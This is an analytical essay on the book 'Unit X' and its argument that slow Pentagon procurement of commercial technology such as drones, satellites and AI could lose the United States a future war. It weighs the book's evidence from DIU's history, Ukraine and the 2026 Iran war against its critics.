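# "Unit X" by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff: the book's thesis and argument

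## What is "Unit X", and what does it claim?

*Unit X*, subtitled *How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Future of War*, is a 2024 book by Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff about the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a small office that buys commercial technology for the US military. The Pentagon opened the office in Silicon Valley in 2015, and Shah and Kirchhoff took it over a year later, after a poor start. The book is partly a memoir of that time. It also argues that the United States could lose a future war unless its armed forces learn to buy software, drones, satellites and artificial intelligence from the companies that now make the best versions.

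Shah and Kirchhoff begin with a story from 2006, when Shah was flying an F-16 fighter over Iraq on his first combat deployment, often close to Iran. He retells it in *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview about the book. He circled above ground troops at 500 miles an hour, and the jet had no moving map to show him where he was. Straying too far into Iran could have caused an international incident. Yet anyone who rented a Cessna that year could carry an iPAQ, a handheld computer made by Compaq, and download a moving map for about $100. Shah and several others in his squadron put the software on their own iPAQs and flew with them.

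Shah says the episode made him wonder why one of the world's most advanced fighters had fallen behind civilian software. He does not blame the people at the front, who he says were using similar workarounds all over the military. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who said the Pentagon had an "innovation adoption problem" and no shortage of innovation. Ten years later, Shah visited the Air Force's command center in Qatar and found software older than the officers using it, according to Arthur Herman's *Wall Street Journal* review, excerpted by the Hudson Institute. Both scenes are good evidence about software but weaker evidence about weapons, since the iPAQ was a $300 addition to a fighter that only a large traditional contractor could have built.

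### The authors and their office

Shah studied at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania and flew F-16s in the Air National Guard. He still serves part time, according to Simon & Schuster's page for *Unit X*. He co-founded a cybersecurity company, which he sold to Palo Alto Networks, and is now managing partner of Shield Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in technology with both commercial and national security customers. He has a financial interest in the book's advice because his firm backs the kind of company he wants the Pentagon to buy from.

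Kirchhoff built his career in government. He has a Cambridge doctorate, and *Inside Unit X* (2024), a profile by his scholarship program, Gates Cambridge, credits him with several official post-mortems, including reports on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the reconstruction of Iraq and the Ebola epidemic. He joined the Pentagon as an aide in 2009. He later became the senior civilian adviser to General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, and then director of strategic planning at the National Security Council, which advises the president. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* that he spent a few months in spring 2024 in a policy residency at the AI company Anthropic.

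Ash Carter, secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017, created the office. He had forecast in 2001 that commercial technology would outgrow the military's own, and he had Kirchhoff run the working group that drew up the concept. Carter called it the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, hence "Unit X"; the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" in 2018, when it made the office permanent. In Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja's *How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Future of War* (2024), another podcast interview, Kirchhoff describes the office's purpose as buying hardware and software from technology companies that did not sell to the military, and using it in military missions. Shah adds that Carter also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys technology in general and how it thinks about fighting. Shah used to say that the office could close if the rest of the Pentagon adopted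 its buying methods.

The first version of the office struggled. In ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents*, Kirchhoff recalls sitting on a folding chair during a briefing there and feeling glad he did not work at the office. Carter sent Todd Park, a former White House technology chief, to find out what was wrong. In May 2016, Carter relaunched the office under Shah, Kirchhoff and two other partners, and was unusually open about the earlier failure.

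Shah and Kirchhoff had set conditions, which Kirchhoff calls their "term sheet". They wanted Carter's personal backing, a direct line to him, and what they called waiver authority. Whenever a Pentagon policy blocked the unit's work, the unit could ask the policy's owner to waive it. This covered only the department's own rules, not laws. The owner had 14 days to decide, and a refusal went straight to Carter, so anyone who wanted to stop the unit had to answer to the secretary of defense. Kirchhoff considers waiver authority their most important tool in the early days.

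It did not protect them from Congress. Two days after Carter announced the new leaders, Shah learned that two congressional staffers had cut the unit's next budget to zero. He and Kirchhoff flew to Washington to fight the cut, and Congress restored the money, providing $30 million for their first full year. By 2024 the unit had a budget of just under $1 billion and was permanently established in law. Owen West has directed it since January 2026.

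Carter launched the unit and Shah and Kirchhoff rescued it, so the publisher gives them too much credit by describing them as the men who "launched" it. Neither stayed long. Kirchhoff left in 2017 and Shah in February 2018.

### How the Pentagon buys things

Much of the book is about procurement. Five large contractors, known as the "primes", build most major US weapons: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Dynamics. The Pentagon usually specifies in advance everything a weapon must do. A prime then builds it under the federal acquisition rules and keeps special accounts for the Pentagon's auditors. Kirchhoff concedes that there is a reason for this system. With one buyer and two or three possible sellers, ordinary competition will not hold down the price, so auditors have to.

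A "program of record" is a weapon or system with its own continuing line in the defense budget. The F-35 fighter is one, and it appears on the book's cover beside an iPhone. Kirchhoff explains the pairing by noting that the F-35's design froze in 2001 and the jet became fully operational in 2016, while the iPhone gets a new processor every year.

Startups rarely reach a program of record. A company may build a working prototype and then find nobody in the Pentagon with money to buy it in quantity. People in the business call the gap between a prototype and a funded product in soldiers' hands the "valley of death". To help companies cross it, DIU relies on Other Transaction Authority (OTA), a legal power from 1958 to sign contracts outside the ordinary acquisition rules. In 2016 the unit used that power to create the Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO), a fast competition for a pilot contract,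 which can become a production contract without a second competition.

DIU mostly buys dual-use technology, such as small drones and satellite imaging, which has both civilian and military uses. China's policy of military-civil fusion requires civilian companies to make such technology available to the armed forces. Some dual-use products end up in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Kirchhoff told Cowen that such weapons "are here to stay".

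### How the book is built

The book has an introduction, nine chapters and a conclusion, and its character changes about halfway through. Glenn Gerstell, in *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*, prefers the first half, a first-person account of the start-up years. Gerstell was general counsel of the National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020 and knows the bureaucracy it describes. Mustafa Bilal (2025), a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, compares the narrative to a mission log and gives page references for its events. The staffers cut the budget on page 34. On page 56 Shah and Kirchhoff are in Qatar, where Air Force crews plan midair refueling by moving pucks around a whiteboard. Chapter four covers Capella Space, a startup with a small radar satellite that can see through clouds, and how the Pentagon failed to buy it. The OTA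 breakthrough comes around page 100.

The second half of the book covers the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and on which Kirchhoff served. It also covers China, the authors' later careers in venture capital, and Ukraine, which they visited together during the war. Sebastian Gebski, a reader on Goodreads' *Unit X* (2024) page, places the current wars in chapters seven and eight and the outlook in chapter nine. Shah adds five pages of policy proposals that go well beyond procurement, including mandatory national service and changes to the immigration system.

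In the first half of the book, Shah and Kirchhoff report what they did and whom they fought. By the second half they have left the unit and write as visitors, commission members and investors, a shift that matters for anyone weighing the book as evidence.

Reviewers mostly liked "Unit X". The *Financial Times* shortlisted it for its 2024 business book of the year. Gerstell gave it the top rating, while Bilal called it "essential reading" but "rather one-sided". About two thirds of the roughly 1,360 people who rated it on Goodreads gave it four or five stars.

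### The argument

Put in order, the thesis is a chain of six claims:

1. Technology decides who wins wars.
2. The leading edge of technology has moved from government laboratories to commercial companies.
3. The Pentagon cannot buy from those companies fast enough.
4. Rivals are closing in, so the United States might lose a war to China.
5. DIU's method of buying works.
6. The Pentagon should therefore shift money toward new suppliers, and Silicon Valley should take part.

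Shah and Kirchhoff argue most fully for the second and third claims, about the lead of commercial companies and the Pentagon's slowness, and they give causes that a reader can check. In the introduction, on pages 15 to 17 by Bilal's count, they blame red tape, dependence on the prime contractors and a cultural break with Silicon Valley, which they date to the 1990s. According to the interviews, federal research spending went flat after the Cold War while the consumer technology market took off. A contract under the ordinary rules takes 18 to 24 months, but a startup has to prove itself to its investors about every 18 months. Many investors therefore told young companies to stay away from the government, and Shah got the same advice with his first startup.

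*Unit X* treats the idea that technology decides wars largely as a premise. It concludes that "the Pentagon will not win a future war without embracing emerging technology" at least as much as its adversaries do (page 241, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-5 ~ Unit X* (2025), a wargamer's review). Taken literally, this makes new technology necessary for victory, but a country could have it and still lose because it lacked shells or soldiers. Shah went further on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, calling innovation "the determinant" of who will win the contest between democracy and autocracy. Shah and Kirchhoff support both versions mainly with examples, above all the war in Ukraine.

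The book's urgency comes from China, which it mentions 225 times by Bilal's count. Its starkest sentence, on page 14, is a hedged forecast that the United States "might very well suffer an outright defeat" in a conflict with China. In another passage, quoted by ChinaTalk, Shah and Kirchhoff describe the Pentagon's habit of extending last year's programs and budgets as a strategy for losing. Kirchhoff had given a reason for the forecast in a separate 2023 essay for the Hoover Institution. There he borrowed the "innovator's dilemma" from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who used the phrase for successful companies that fail to switch to the technology that will prevail in the future. The analogy explains how the strongest military in the world could fall behind, but it doesn't show that this is happening.

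"Unit X" supports DIU's method with stories, then lists seven ingredients of the successes (pages 242 and 243): urgent military problems, real technology, protection from the top, "healthy irreverence", flexible money, a readiness to fight entrenched interests while co-opting them, and a determined team. The list is plausible, but it comes from two former managers explaining their own success. The closest thing to a test is a contrast they hardly planned, between the office that struggled in 2015 and the one that took off in 2016. The mission and founder stayed the same, but the leaders, the access to Carter, the waivers and the contracting method all changed within a few months, so nobody can tell from this case which of those changes mattered.

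In the book, Shah and Kirchhoff ask the Pentagon for "a careful balance" between fitting older systems with new technology and building entirely new ones. They were blunter after it was published. Kirchhoff told Cowen that the country should spend "way less money on legacy systems", and named tanks and aircraft carriers. Shah noted that Replicator, the Pentagon's main program for buying autonomous drones in quantity, took about 0.7 percent of weapons spending, and asked whether the right share was 1 percent or 5. He did not pick one, but said the choice is hard because everyone favors innovation until somebody has to decide how many fewer ships, jets and troops to pay for.

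Shah and Kirchhoff want Silicon Valley companies to sell to the military, and they want engineers who object to such work on moral grounds to reconsider.

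## Why does the book say the Pentagon could lose a future war?

The warning in "Unit X" goes back to a forecast Ash Carter made in 2001, when he was a Harvard professor. In his Hoover Institution essay *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?*, Kirchhoff (2023) quotes Carter's prediction that future defense innovations would "largely be derivatives of technology developed and marketed by commercial companies". This technology was becoming global, so rivals could buy it too. Carter concluded that to keep its edge, the US military had to be "the world's fastest adapter and adopter of commercial technology".

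Kirchhoff backs the forecast with figures. By 2015, Google and Apple were each worth more on the stock market than the entire US defense industry, and Apple had enough cash to buy all the prime defense contractors. The private sector was spending more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government. Even in the Navy's Aegis destroyers, 96 percent of the components were commercially available.

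On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he used another comparison to explain why investors avoided defense. He said the Pentagon spends about $280 billion a year on weapons, while the consumer technology market is $25 trillion, so a venture capitalist who hears a pitch for each will fund the consumer one. As annual sales, $25 trillion would be roughly a quarter of the world economy, so the figure may be a stock-market value, which isn't comparable to a yearly budget. The three-to-one research ratio is more reliable, though it also counts spending on things like new medicines.

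### Fewer contractors, slower contracts

While the technology market grew, the defense industry shrank to a few companies. In 1993, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told the heads of the big contractors over dinner at the Pentagon that budgets after the Cold War could not support them all. The industry calls the dinner the "last supper", and the mergers that followed produced today's five prime contractors. Kirchhoff told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that Perry had a real worry about shrinking budgets, but the result was "a disaster for the nation".

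He compares the prime contractors to electric utilities. He says they are so loaded with requirements and audits that they innovate slowly and overrun their budgets, though they still build "some phenomenal technology". But the government wrote those requirements, and they would have burdened twenty contractors as much as they burden five, so the mergers explain the lack of competition better than they explain the slow work.

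The same rules keep new companies out. A startup that wants an ordinary Pentagon contract has to set up a cost-accounting system that it needs for no other customer, and it can run out of money during the wait of 18 to 24 months. Shah says the average acquisition process takes three to four years. Kirchhoff says that when he and Shah arrived in 2016, some investors not only advised against government work but pulled their money out of startups that sought it.

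### The fighter and the phone

The F-35 and the iPhone on the book's cover stand for these two ways of building things. Kirchhoff told Cowen that the Pentagon froze the fighter's design when it gave Lockheed Martin the production contract in 2001, so a $2 trillion program is now producing jets with slower processors than people's phones.

He concludes from this that if the AI of 2027 will beat the AI of 2026 on the battlefield, the military should get its AI "from the commercial system of production" rather than from the traditional arms industry.

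The argument works better for AI than for aircraft, because the Pentagon can buy next year's AI on the commercial market, where no company sells stealth fighters. Much still depends on Kirchhoff's "if". A new model may write better code than the old one without being any better at telling a tank from a decoy. Someone also has to fit it into a weapon and test it there, which is where the F-35 ran into trouble. In *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, Hartung recalls that the jet's backers promised a revolution in procurement, with better aircraft sooner and for less money. Its software has been a persistent problem ever since, and he expects autonomous weapons to be harder still.

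The Pentagon has since followed much of Kirchhoff's advice. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the department has put large language models on its classified and unclassified networks, where three million people can use them. US forces also used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now wants an "AI-first" force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which doubts that the military can change that quickly.

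### What Shah and Kirchhoff saw in Ukraine

These problems could lose a war only if technology matters greatly in war. Shah and Kirchhoff's main evidence that it does is Ukraine, which they describe as the war their unit had envisioned. *Ukraine and the Battlefield of the Future*, an edited excerpt from the book, begins with Capella Space, the radar satellite startup that the Pentagon had earlier failed to fund in full. Capella's satellites picked up the Russian buildup in early 2022. While Vladimir Putin was denying that he would invade, the Pentagon gave one of the company's images to CNN.

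After the invasion, Russia jammed Ukrainian radios, and Ukrainian troops switched to Android phones and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Civilians reported Russian positions through a government app they already used to pay taxes and renew passports.

The most telling example is about artillery. Andrey Liscovich, a former Uber executive who was shipping supplies to the front, learned that a gun crew often needs 60 rounds to hit a target when nobody can correct its aim. With a commercial drone watching where the shells land, the same crew needs five or fewer. That is an enormous gain for an army short of shells, but the drone only makes the gun more efficient and can't replace it.

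The Pentagon, by contrast, struggled to deliver commercial equipment. Its emergency powers allowed it to ship only what it had already bought and stored, and it had bought very little of what DIU had developed. Its networks automatically marked commercial satellite images as closed to foreigners, even when CNN was showing the same images. An order for backpack-sized communication units got lost, and a DIU official had to fly to Stuttgart and spend five hours finding it in a spreadsheet. These episodes are among the book's best evidence that the Pentagon is too slow, because they happened during a war and delayed help to an ally.

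Kirchhoff said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Ukraine had pulled all 31 of its American Abrams tanks back from the front after Russian drones destroyed or disabled a quarter of them. He suggested that this might be "the end of a century of manned mechanized warfare". About eight tanks is a small sample for such a broad claim.

Shah and Kirchhoff (2024) open their September essay for *The New York Times*, *The U.S. Military Is Not Ready for the New Era of Warfare*, with the First Matabele War of 1893 and 1894, which they say "foretold the future". In its first battle, about 700 men on the British South Africa Company's side used Maxim machine guns to beat a far larger Ndebele force. The Maxim gun was so decisive there because only one side had it. By 1914 all the main European armies had machine guns, and the result on the Western Front was years of stalemate.

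### Useful or decisive?

The war in Ukraine looks more like 1914 than 1893, because both sides have the new weapons. Shah and Kirchhoff report that Russia put powerful jammers every six miles along the front, and that by one British estimate Ukraine was losing 5,000 drones a month. Russia attacked power stations with Iranian drones that cost $20,000 each, and Ukraine had to shoot them down with missiles costing $140,000 to $500,000. American manufacturers had made 82 percent of the Iranian drones' components. These facts are good evidence that commercial technology changes how armies fight, but they don't show that it decides who wins.

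The best-known objection came from Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. Eight months into the war, he said that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine" and that what mattered was "hardcore production of really serious weaponry". He told listeners that whenever somebody boasted about a DIU project, they should ask when it would go into production, in what numbers, at what unit cost, and how it would work against China.

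Shah and Kirchhoff partly agree with LaPlante. They write that he is "not altogether wrong", since the war has confirmed the importance of tanks, howitzers and the companies that build them, and they call startups "only modest players in the war compared with the primes". But they argue that commercial technology makes the old weapons more effective and also helps to defeat them, so it would be a mistake to read the war as a return to the old ways of fighting. They compare the B-21 bomber, which reportedly costs $692 million, with an Anduril attack drone that costs about $250,000. One bomber costs as much as nearly 2,800 of the drones, though Shah and Kirchhoff accept that some missions need a stealth bomber.

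This answers the claim that Silicon Valley did not matter in Ukraine, but not LaPlante's questions about numbers and production. In a July 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*, Shah and Kirchhoff came closer to his position. They wrote that none of the Ukrainian startups could produce enough to change the course of the war, and that "innovation alone doesn't win wars".

Conditions in Ukraine may also have made drones look more effective than they would be in other wars. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk points out in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air or has managed large-scale maneuvers with armor since mid-2023. Small infantry units attack fixed defenses through minefields, and cheap short-range drones are very effective against these units. Drones might be less effective against an army that could destroy their crews from the air. A Ukrainian-born contributor to War on the Rocks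 likewise asks whether Ukraine, which did its best with what it had, is a useful model for a Western war against China or Russia.

Shah and Kirchhoff worry most about Taiwan. They acknowledge that it would be much harder to defend than Ukraine, because China could blockade the island and the war could be effectively over before the United States could stop it. (They also write, wrongly, that 7,000 miles of ocean separate Taipei from permanent US forces. There are American bases on Okinawa, about 400 miles away.) Ukraine has had years to improve its drones in battle and can get supplies across its land border with Poland. Taiwan might have neither advantage, so it and the United States would need the right weapons in stock before the war began. Buying weapons slowly is therefore more dangerous than it was in Ukraine, but LaPlante's questions about production are also harder to avoid.

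Kirchhoff also fears China's hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can steer, making it hard for defenders to predict where they will land. He told Cowen that they would shift the balance of military power more than anything else over the next five years. If he is right, aircraft carriers are in danger. But hypersonic missiles come from state weapons programs, not the consumer market, so they support his alarm about China better than his case for Silicon Valley.

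### The "miracle weapons" objection

Other critics doubt that better technology would have helped in America's recent wars. In *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*, a Responsible Statecraft reviewer agrees with Shah and Kirchhoff that much military equipment is badly out of date, but objects to a passage in which they recall the ability of the United States to "unquestionably win wars", and asks when that last happened. The reviewer argues that the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly well trained and well armed, and that they failed because no technology could have accomplished their missions.

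Hartung also argues that earlier military technologies fell short of their promises. The "electronic battlefield" was supposed to cut Viet Cong supply lines, and Ronald Reagan promised a shield that no missile could penetrate. Later, the "revolution in military affairs" was supposed to give the United States a decisive advantage through precision weapons and better communications. According to Hartung, none of these enabled the country to win wars against weaker opponents armed with simple weapons such as roadside bombs. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* includes the drones of the war on terror as another example. These objections come from one side of the debate, since Hartung works at the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft and favors a more restrained foreign policy.

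The record is more mixed than Hartung suggests. Scharre notes that stealth, precision weapons and GPS helped the United States defeat the Iraqi army in 1991, and that American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. Technology helped win those battles, but the occupation that followed failed. The fighting in a war over Taiwan would be more like 1991 than the occupation of Iraq, so the failures against insurgents are weak evidence about whether the Pentagon could lose such a war. They are stronger evidence against Shah's claim that innovation will determine whether democracy or autocracy prevails.

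Sam Winter-Levy reviewed the book for *Foreign Policy* under the headline "Silicon Valley Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare—Yet". He found it "readable and insightful" but "at times hyperbolic", according to the encyclopedia entry *Unit X (book)*. Bilal complains that Shah and Kirchhoff do not explain how war would change once AI and drone swarms were common.

### After the book: Ukraine and Iran in 2025 and 2026

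Events since publication have strengthened the case for drones. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones worth less than $150,000 and inflicted up to $7 billion of losses in strategic bombers, Brose (2025) estimates. Christian Brose is an executive at Anduril, which sells drones, but even a much lower figure for the damage would far exceed the value of the drones. Scharre reports that drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. LaPlante's dismissal of the "tech bros" now looks mistaken, though his insistence on production still looks right.

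In the war with Iran, between February 28 and April 8, 2026, American forces dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. When Scharre's article appeared in June, the Iranian regime remained in power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

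Cost was a large part of the problem. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or, by some recent estimates, $7,000. The United States used up roughly half of its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile defense system. Shah and Kirchhoff had described the same cost imbalance in the Ukraine war two years earlier.

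Even so, cheap technology does not fully explain how the war went. Iranian missiles, not drones, destroyed a $300 million E-3 early warning aircraft and hit five refueling planes. The United States also failed to reach its objectives despite overwhelming firepower, and the reviewer in Responsible Statecraft had made a similar point about Iraq and Afghanistan.

Scharre agrees with Shah and Kirchhoff that the Pentagon adapts too slowly, but he doubts that faster adoption can restore its former lead. Small drones use parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, and Washington cannot stop other countries from building them in large numbers. AI spreads almost as easily. Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train them on the output of American models. Scharre thinks that export controls on chips and tighter security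 at AI companies could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, but he does not expect the lead to last.

Scharre argues that the advantage goes to the military that makes the best use of technology everyone has. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, but it gave control of naval aviation to its air force and fell behind Japan and the United States before World War II. Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the technology gap between opponents averaged less than three years.

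Kirchhoff has conceded much of this. "Our margins are always going to be thin", he said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, because the technology spreads and any advantage will be temporary. In Militarnyi's *Green Flag Ventures Founder*, an investor quotes the head of technology in a Ukrainian battalion on how short these advantages have become. In 2022, he said, a new development lasted about seven months before the Russians found a countermeasure. By the first half of 2025, his unit sometimes had to change things within a month or six weeks.

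A narrower version of the book's warning is more convincing. New technology probably won't make the United States dominant again, but a military that can't adopt it could lose to one that can. Carter's 2001 formula already implied this, since he called for being the fastest adopter rather than the best inventor. The United States is far from being the fastest adopter. Ukraine, with less than a hundredth of US GDP, produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000.

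## Does the Defense Innovation Unit show how to close the gap?

Shah and Kirchhoff's remedy for the Pentagon's slow buying began with one sentence in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. On their fourth day in charge of DIU, Lauren Dailey, a 29-year-old contracting specialist on its staff, told them she had found a "giant loophole" in section 815 of the latest act. The Pentagon could already use Other Transaction Authority (OTA) to pay for prototypes, and section 815 also let it move a successful prototype straight into production. Dailey had written a 20-page paper on how DIU could use this, and the next day she and Kirchhoff flew to Washington to make the case to the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy and its senior lawyers. Kirchhoff told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that within two weeks they had permission and Carter's approval.

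### From a problem to a contract

Dailey's idea became the Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the steps in GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025):

1. A military unit brings DIU a problem, and DIU checks that commercial companies sell something that might solve it.
2. DIU publishes a short description of the problem. Companies have about ten days to answer, usually in no more than five pages or 15 slides.
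3. DIU invites the most promising companies to pitch, asks the best of them for full proposals and negotiates a contract. It aims to finish this within 60 to 90 days.
4. The company builds and tests a prototype over 12 to 24 months.
5. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can buy it in quantity without a new competition, because the company has already won one.

Kirchhoff illustrates the last step with a company that proves one drone works and can sell the Army 10,000 the next day. The earlier steps also help, because DIU describes a problem and lets companies propose solutions. When it wanted to link government and commercial satellites into a kind of internet in space, it received 132 proposals and signed nine agreements.

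Kirchhoff told Cowen that the method produces contracts in 30 to 60 days. In the podcast interview with Goldsmith and colleagues, he said 10 to 14 days. GAO checked the agreements DIU signed from fiscal year 2016 through 2023 and found that 85 percent missed the 90-day goal. The average was about 172 days, far longer than Kirchhoff's figures but still less than a third of the time he gives for an ordinary contract.

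According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the flexibility of an OTA comes with less oversight of a contractor's costs than officials have under a standard contract, and many officials switch to standard contracts when production starts. A startup that avoided the Pentagon's paperwork at the prototype stage may therefore face it later.

### What the $70 billion counts

Kirchhoff says the Pentagon had used Dailey's method to buy $39 billion of commercial technology by 2022 and $70 billion by 2024. DIU itself accounts for very little of this. In the 2023 essay that gives the $39 billion figure, he also reports that DIU had signed $892.7 million in contracts by the end of 2021, about 2 percent of that total.

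Both totals seem to include every OTA in the Pentagon, whichever office signed it. Kirchhoff's source for the $39 billion is Harper's article *2021 Brought Another 'Banner Year' for OTAs*, which covers the Pentagon's use of OTAs in general. The yearly amounts in Lofgren's *OTAs and beyond* add up to $38.5 billion for fiscal years 2019 to 2021, of which $10.8 billion went to the COVID-19 response. Citing an earlier GAO review, Edwards (2022) reports that more than $24 billion in prototype money went through consortia, which are standing groups of contractors, and that the medical defense consortium received the most.

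The $70 billion has a similar explanation. GovSpend, a company that tracks government contracts, puts the Pentagon's OTAs at $11 billion in 2022 and nearly $16 billion in 2023. That brings the total for 2019 through 2023 to about $65 billion, not counting earlier years or 2024. Shah was more careful than Kirchhoff when he told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the money had come "through a multiple of organizations".

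Dailey and DIU deserve some credit for the growth. They published a manual so that other offices could copy the CSO, and some did. But Congress created the authority, and many of the contracts didn't involve DIU's kind of competition. Production was also a small part of the total. Of the $14.6 billion in 2021, Lofgren counts $1.1 billion in production OTAs, up from $339 million. The $70 billion is good evidence that the Pentagon likes flexible contracts, but it is weak evidence of how much new technology reached soldiers.

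### The tanker app

The book's best-known success is an app that replaced a whiteboard at the air operations center in Qatar. The center controlled military flights over 21 countries. To plan midair refueling, one group of airmen read figures aloud to a second group, whose computers couldn't communicate with theirs. A third group moved magnetic pucks around the whiteboard. According to Gerstell, the airmen could not keep up with more than 1,500 flights a day, so the center often had to launch a tanker for a single refueling.

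Northrop Grumman was in the eighth year of a ten-year overhaul meant to fix the problem, and the project was late and over budget. DIU put together a team of programmers, who worked with the airmen to figure out what they needed. Kirchhoff writes that the resulting app took 132 days and $1.5 million to build, and did what a $750 million program had not.

DIU replaced one planning tool, while Northrop Grumman was supposed to modernize the center, so the 500-fold difference in cost partly reflects the size of the projects. A fairer comparison is with Kessel Run, the Air Force software office that grew out of the app. Kessel Run overhauled the center's entire command-and-control system, but it finished five years after the app and had grown to 1,200 people. At $100,000 each, a year's pay for them would be $120 million, though they worked on other things too. Commercial methods probably beat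 the traditional program, since Kessel Run finished the job, but finishing it cost more than $1.5 million.

The more useful lesson is that DIU first gave the airmen one working tool, within months, and the Air Force then had a reason to pay for the rest. This order suits software, which programmers can replace piece by piece while people keep using it, but it would be much harder with a submarine.

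### Capella Space and the missing $50 million

Capella Space's experience shows what can happen when a new product threatens an old program. In the mid-2010s, North Korea was learning to build long-range missiles in large numbers, and Pentagon planners feared that it might one day launch more than American interceptors could stop. They wanted to be able to destroy the missiles on the ground, but they would have to find them first, and North Korea is very good at hiding them.

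Radar satellites suited the job, but they need a lot of power and a large antenna, so almost all had been big government spacecraft. Payam Banazadeh, Capella's founder, had worked at NASA on folding a large solar sail to the size of a backpack. He used what he had learned to build a radar satellite small and cheap enough to launch in large numbers.

Kirchhoff told Goldsmith and colleagues that the secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs directed $50 million to DIU for a deal with Capella. The money never arrived. A large contractor, which he does not name, had a spy satellite program that was years late and billions of dollars over budget, and Congress was about to decide whether to continue it. Officials held Capella back because they worried that a cheap alternative would weaken support for the program.

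This is only Kirchhoff's account, and he may be too optimistic about the satellites. He says just a few in the right orbit could have closed the surveillance gap, but a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place for only minutes at a time. Capella survived without the $50 million, partly because DIU had encouraged the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to lead an investment in it. Kirchhoff listed cheap satellite radar among DIU's "initial wins" in his 2023 essay, and a year later he chose Capella as his example of a failure. Both descriptions are fair, since the technology worked but the Pentagon didn't buy it when DIU asked.

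The two congressional staffers who cut DIU's budget to zero in 2016 had pettier reasons. One worked for a member from Indiana and thought more of the money should go there. The other, a veteran, was angry at Carter for refusing him an Air Force plane for a congressional trip, so he had to fly coach. On the way to Washington to fight the cut, Shah and Kirchhoff learned that a Pentagon office had also canceled their government credit cards.

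A later dispute was over the contracting method itself. In 2018 DIU arranged its largest production contract yet, worth up to $950 million, with REAN Cloud, a company that had successfully moved old military software to the cloud. Oracle, which supplied the old system and had not entered the competition, protested to GAO. Before GAO ruled, the Pentagon cut the contract to $65 million and limited it to a single command, when originally any part of the Pentagon could have used it. Kirchhoff says that the exact reasons for the cut are still disputed, but that people in Silicon Valley still cite the case as a reason not to bother with the Pentagon.

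Dailey's method shortens the time between a good idea and a signed contract, but it could not have prevented any of this, because somebody must still provide the money and an established supplier can still object.

### Do pilots add up to reform?

DIU's record is respectable. From fiscal year 2016 through 2023, it signed 450 prototype agreements, worth about $1.7 billion. By its own count, 62 of them led to production, and about half of the projects with a finished prototype had at least one agreement that did. The production deals have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, though a ceiling is only the most that the Pentagon may spend, as the REAN Cloud deal showed.

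Kirchhoff writes that DIU had the highest conversion rate in the department, higher even than DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. But DARPA takes on riskier research, while DIU starts with products that companies have largely developed. DIU's officials told GAO that a prototype can succeed and still not reach production because the military can't find long-term funding. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019. One got a production contract four years later, in 2023, and the other was still waiting.

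More than 90 percent of the money for DIU's prototypes came from the military organizations it worked with. This gives them a stake in the result, but it also makes DIU dependent on the budgets it wants to change.

Kirchhoff was blunter about this in 2023 than in his interviews a year later. He wrote that DIU and the offices modeled on it "have not meaningfully transformed" how the Pentagon adopts new technology or buys large systems. DIU's spending had peaked at 0.01 percent of the defense budget. He also cited a McKinsey estimate that early-stage technology got about 4 percent of national security spending, a share that had not changed significantly and was not due to change over the next five years.

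In 2024 he judged DIU by more modest goals: proving that commercial technology works in military missions, showing startups that the Pentagon can be a good customer, and inspiring other offices to do the same. By then 54 Pentagon organizations were pursuing similar work. He conceded to Goldsmith and colleagues that it was fair to criticize DIU for not producing results at scale. DIU met those goals, but the 2023 verdict matters more to a reader who wants to know how to avoid losing a war.

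The most radical change Kirchhoff's essay describes came from outside the new offices. In 2019 the head of the Marine Corps began giving up its tanks and some of its infantry, artillery and helicopters to make room for drones, missiles and electronic warfare. He was willing to make these cuts and, unlike DIU, had the power to make them because he ran a military service.

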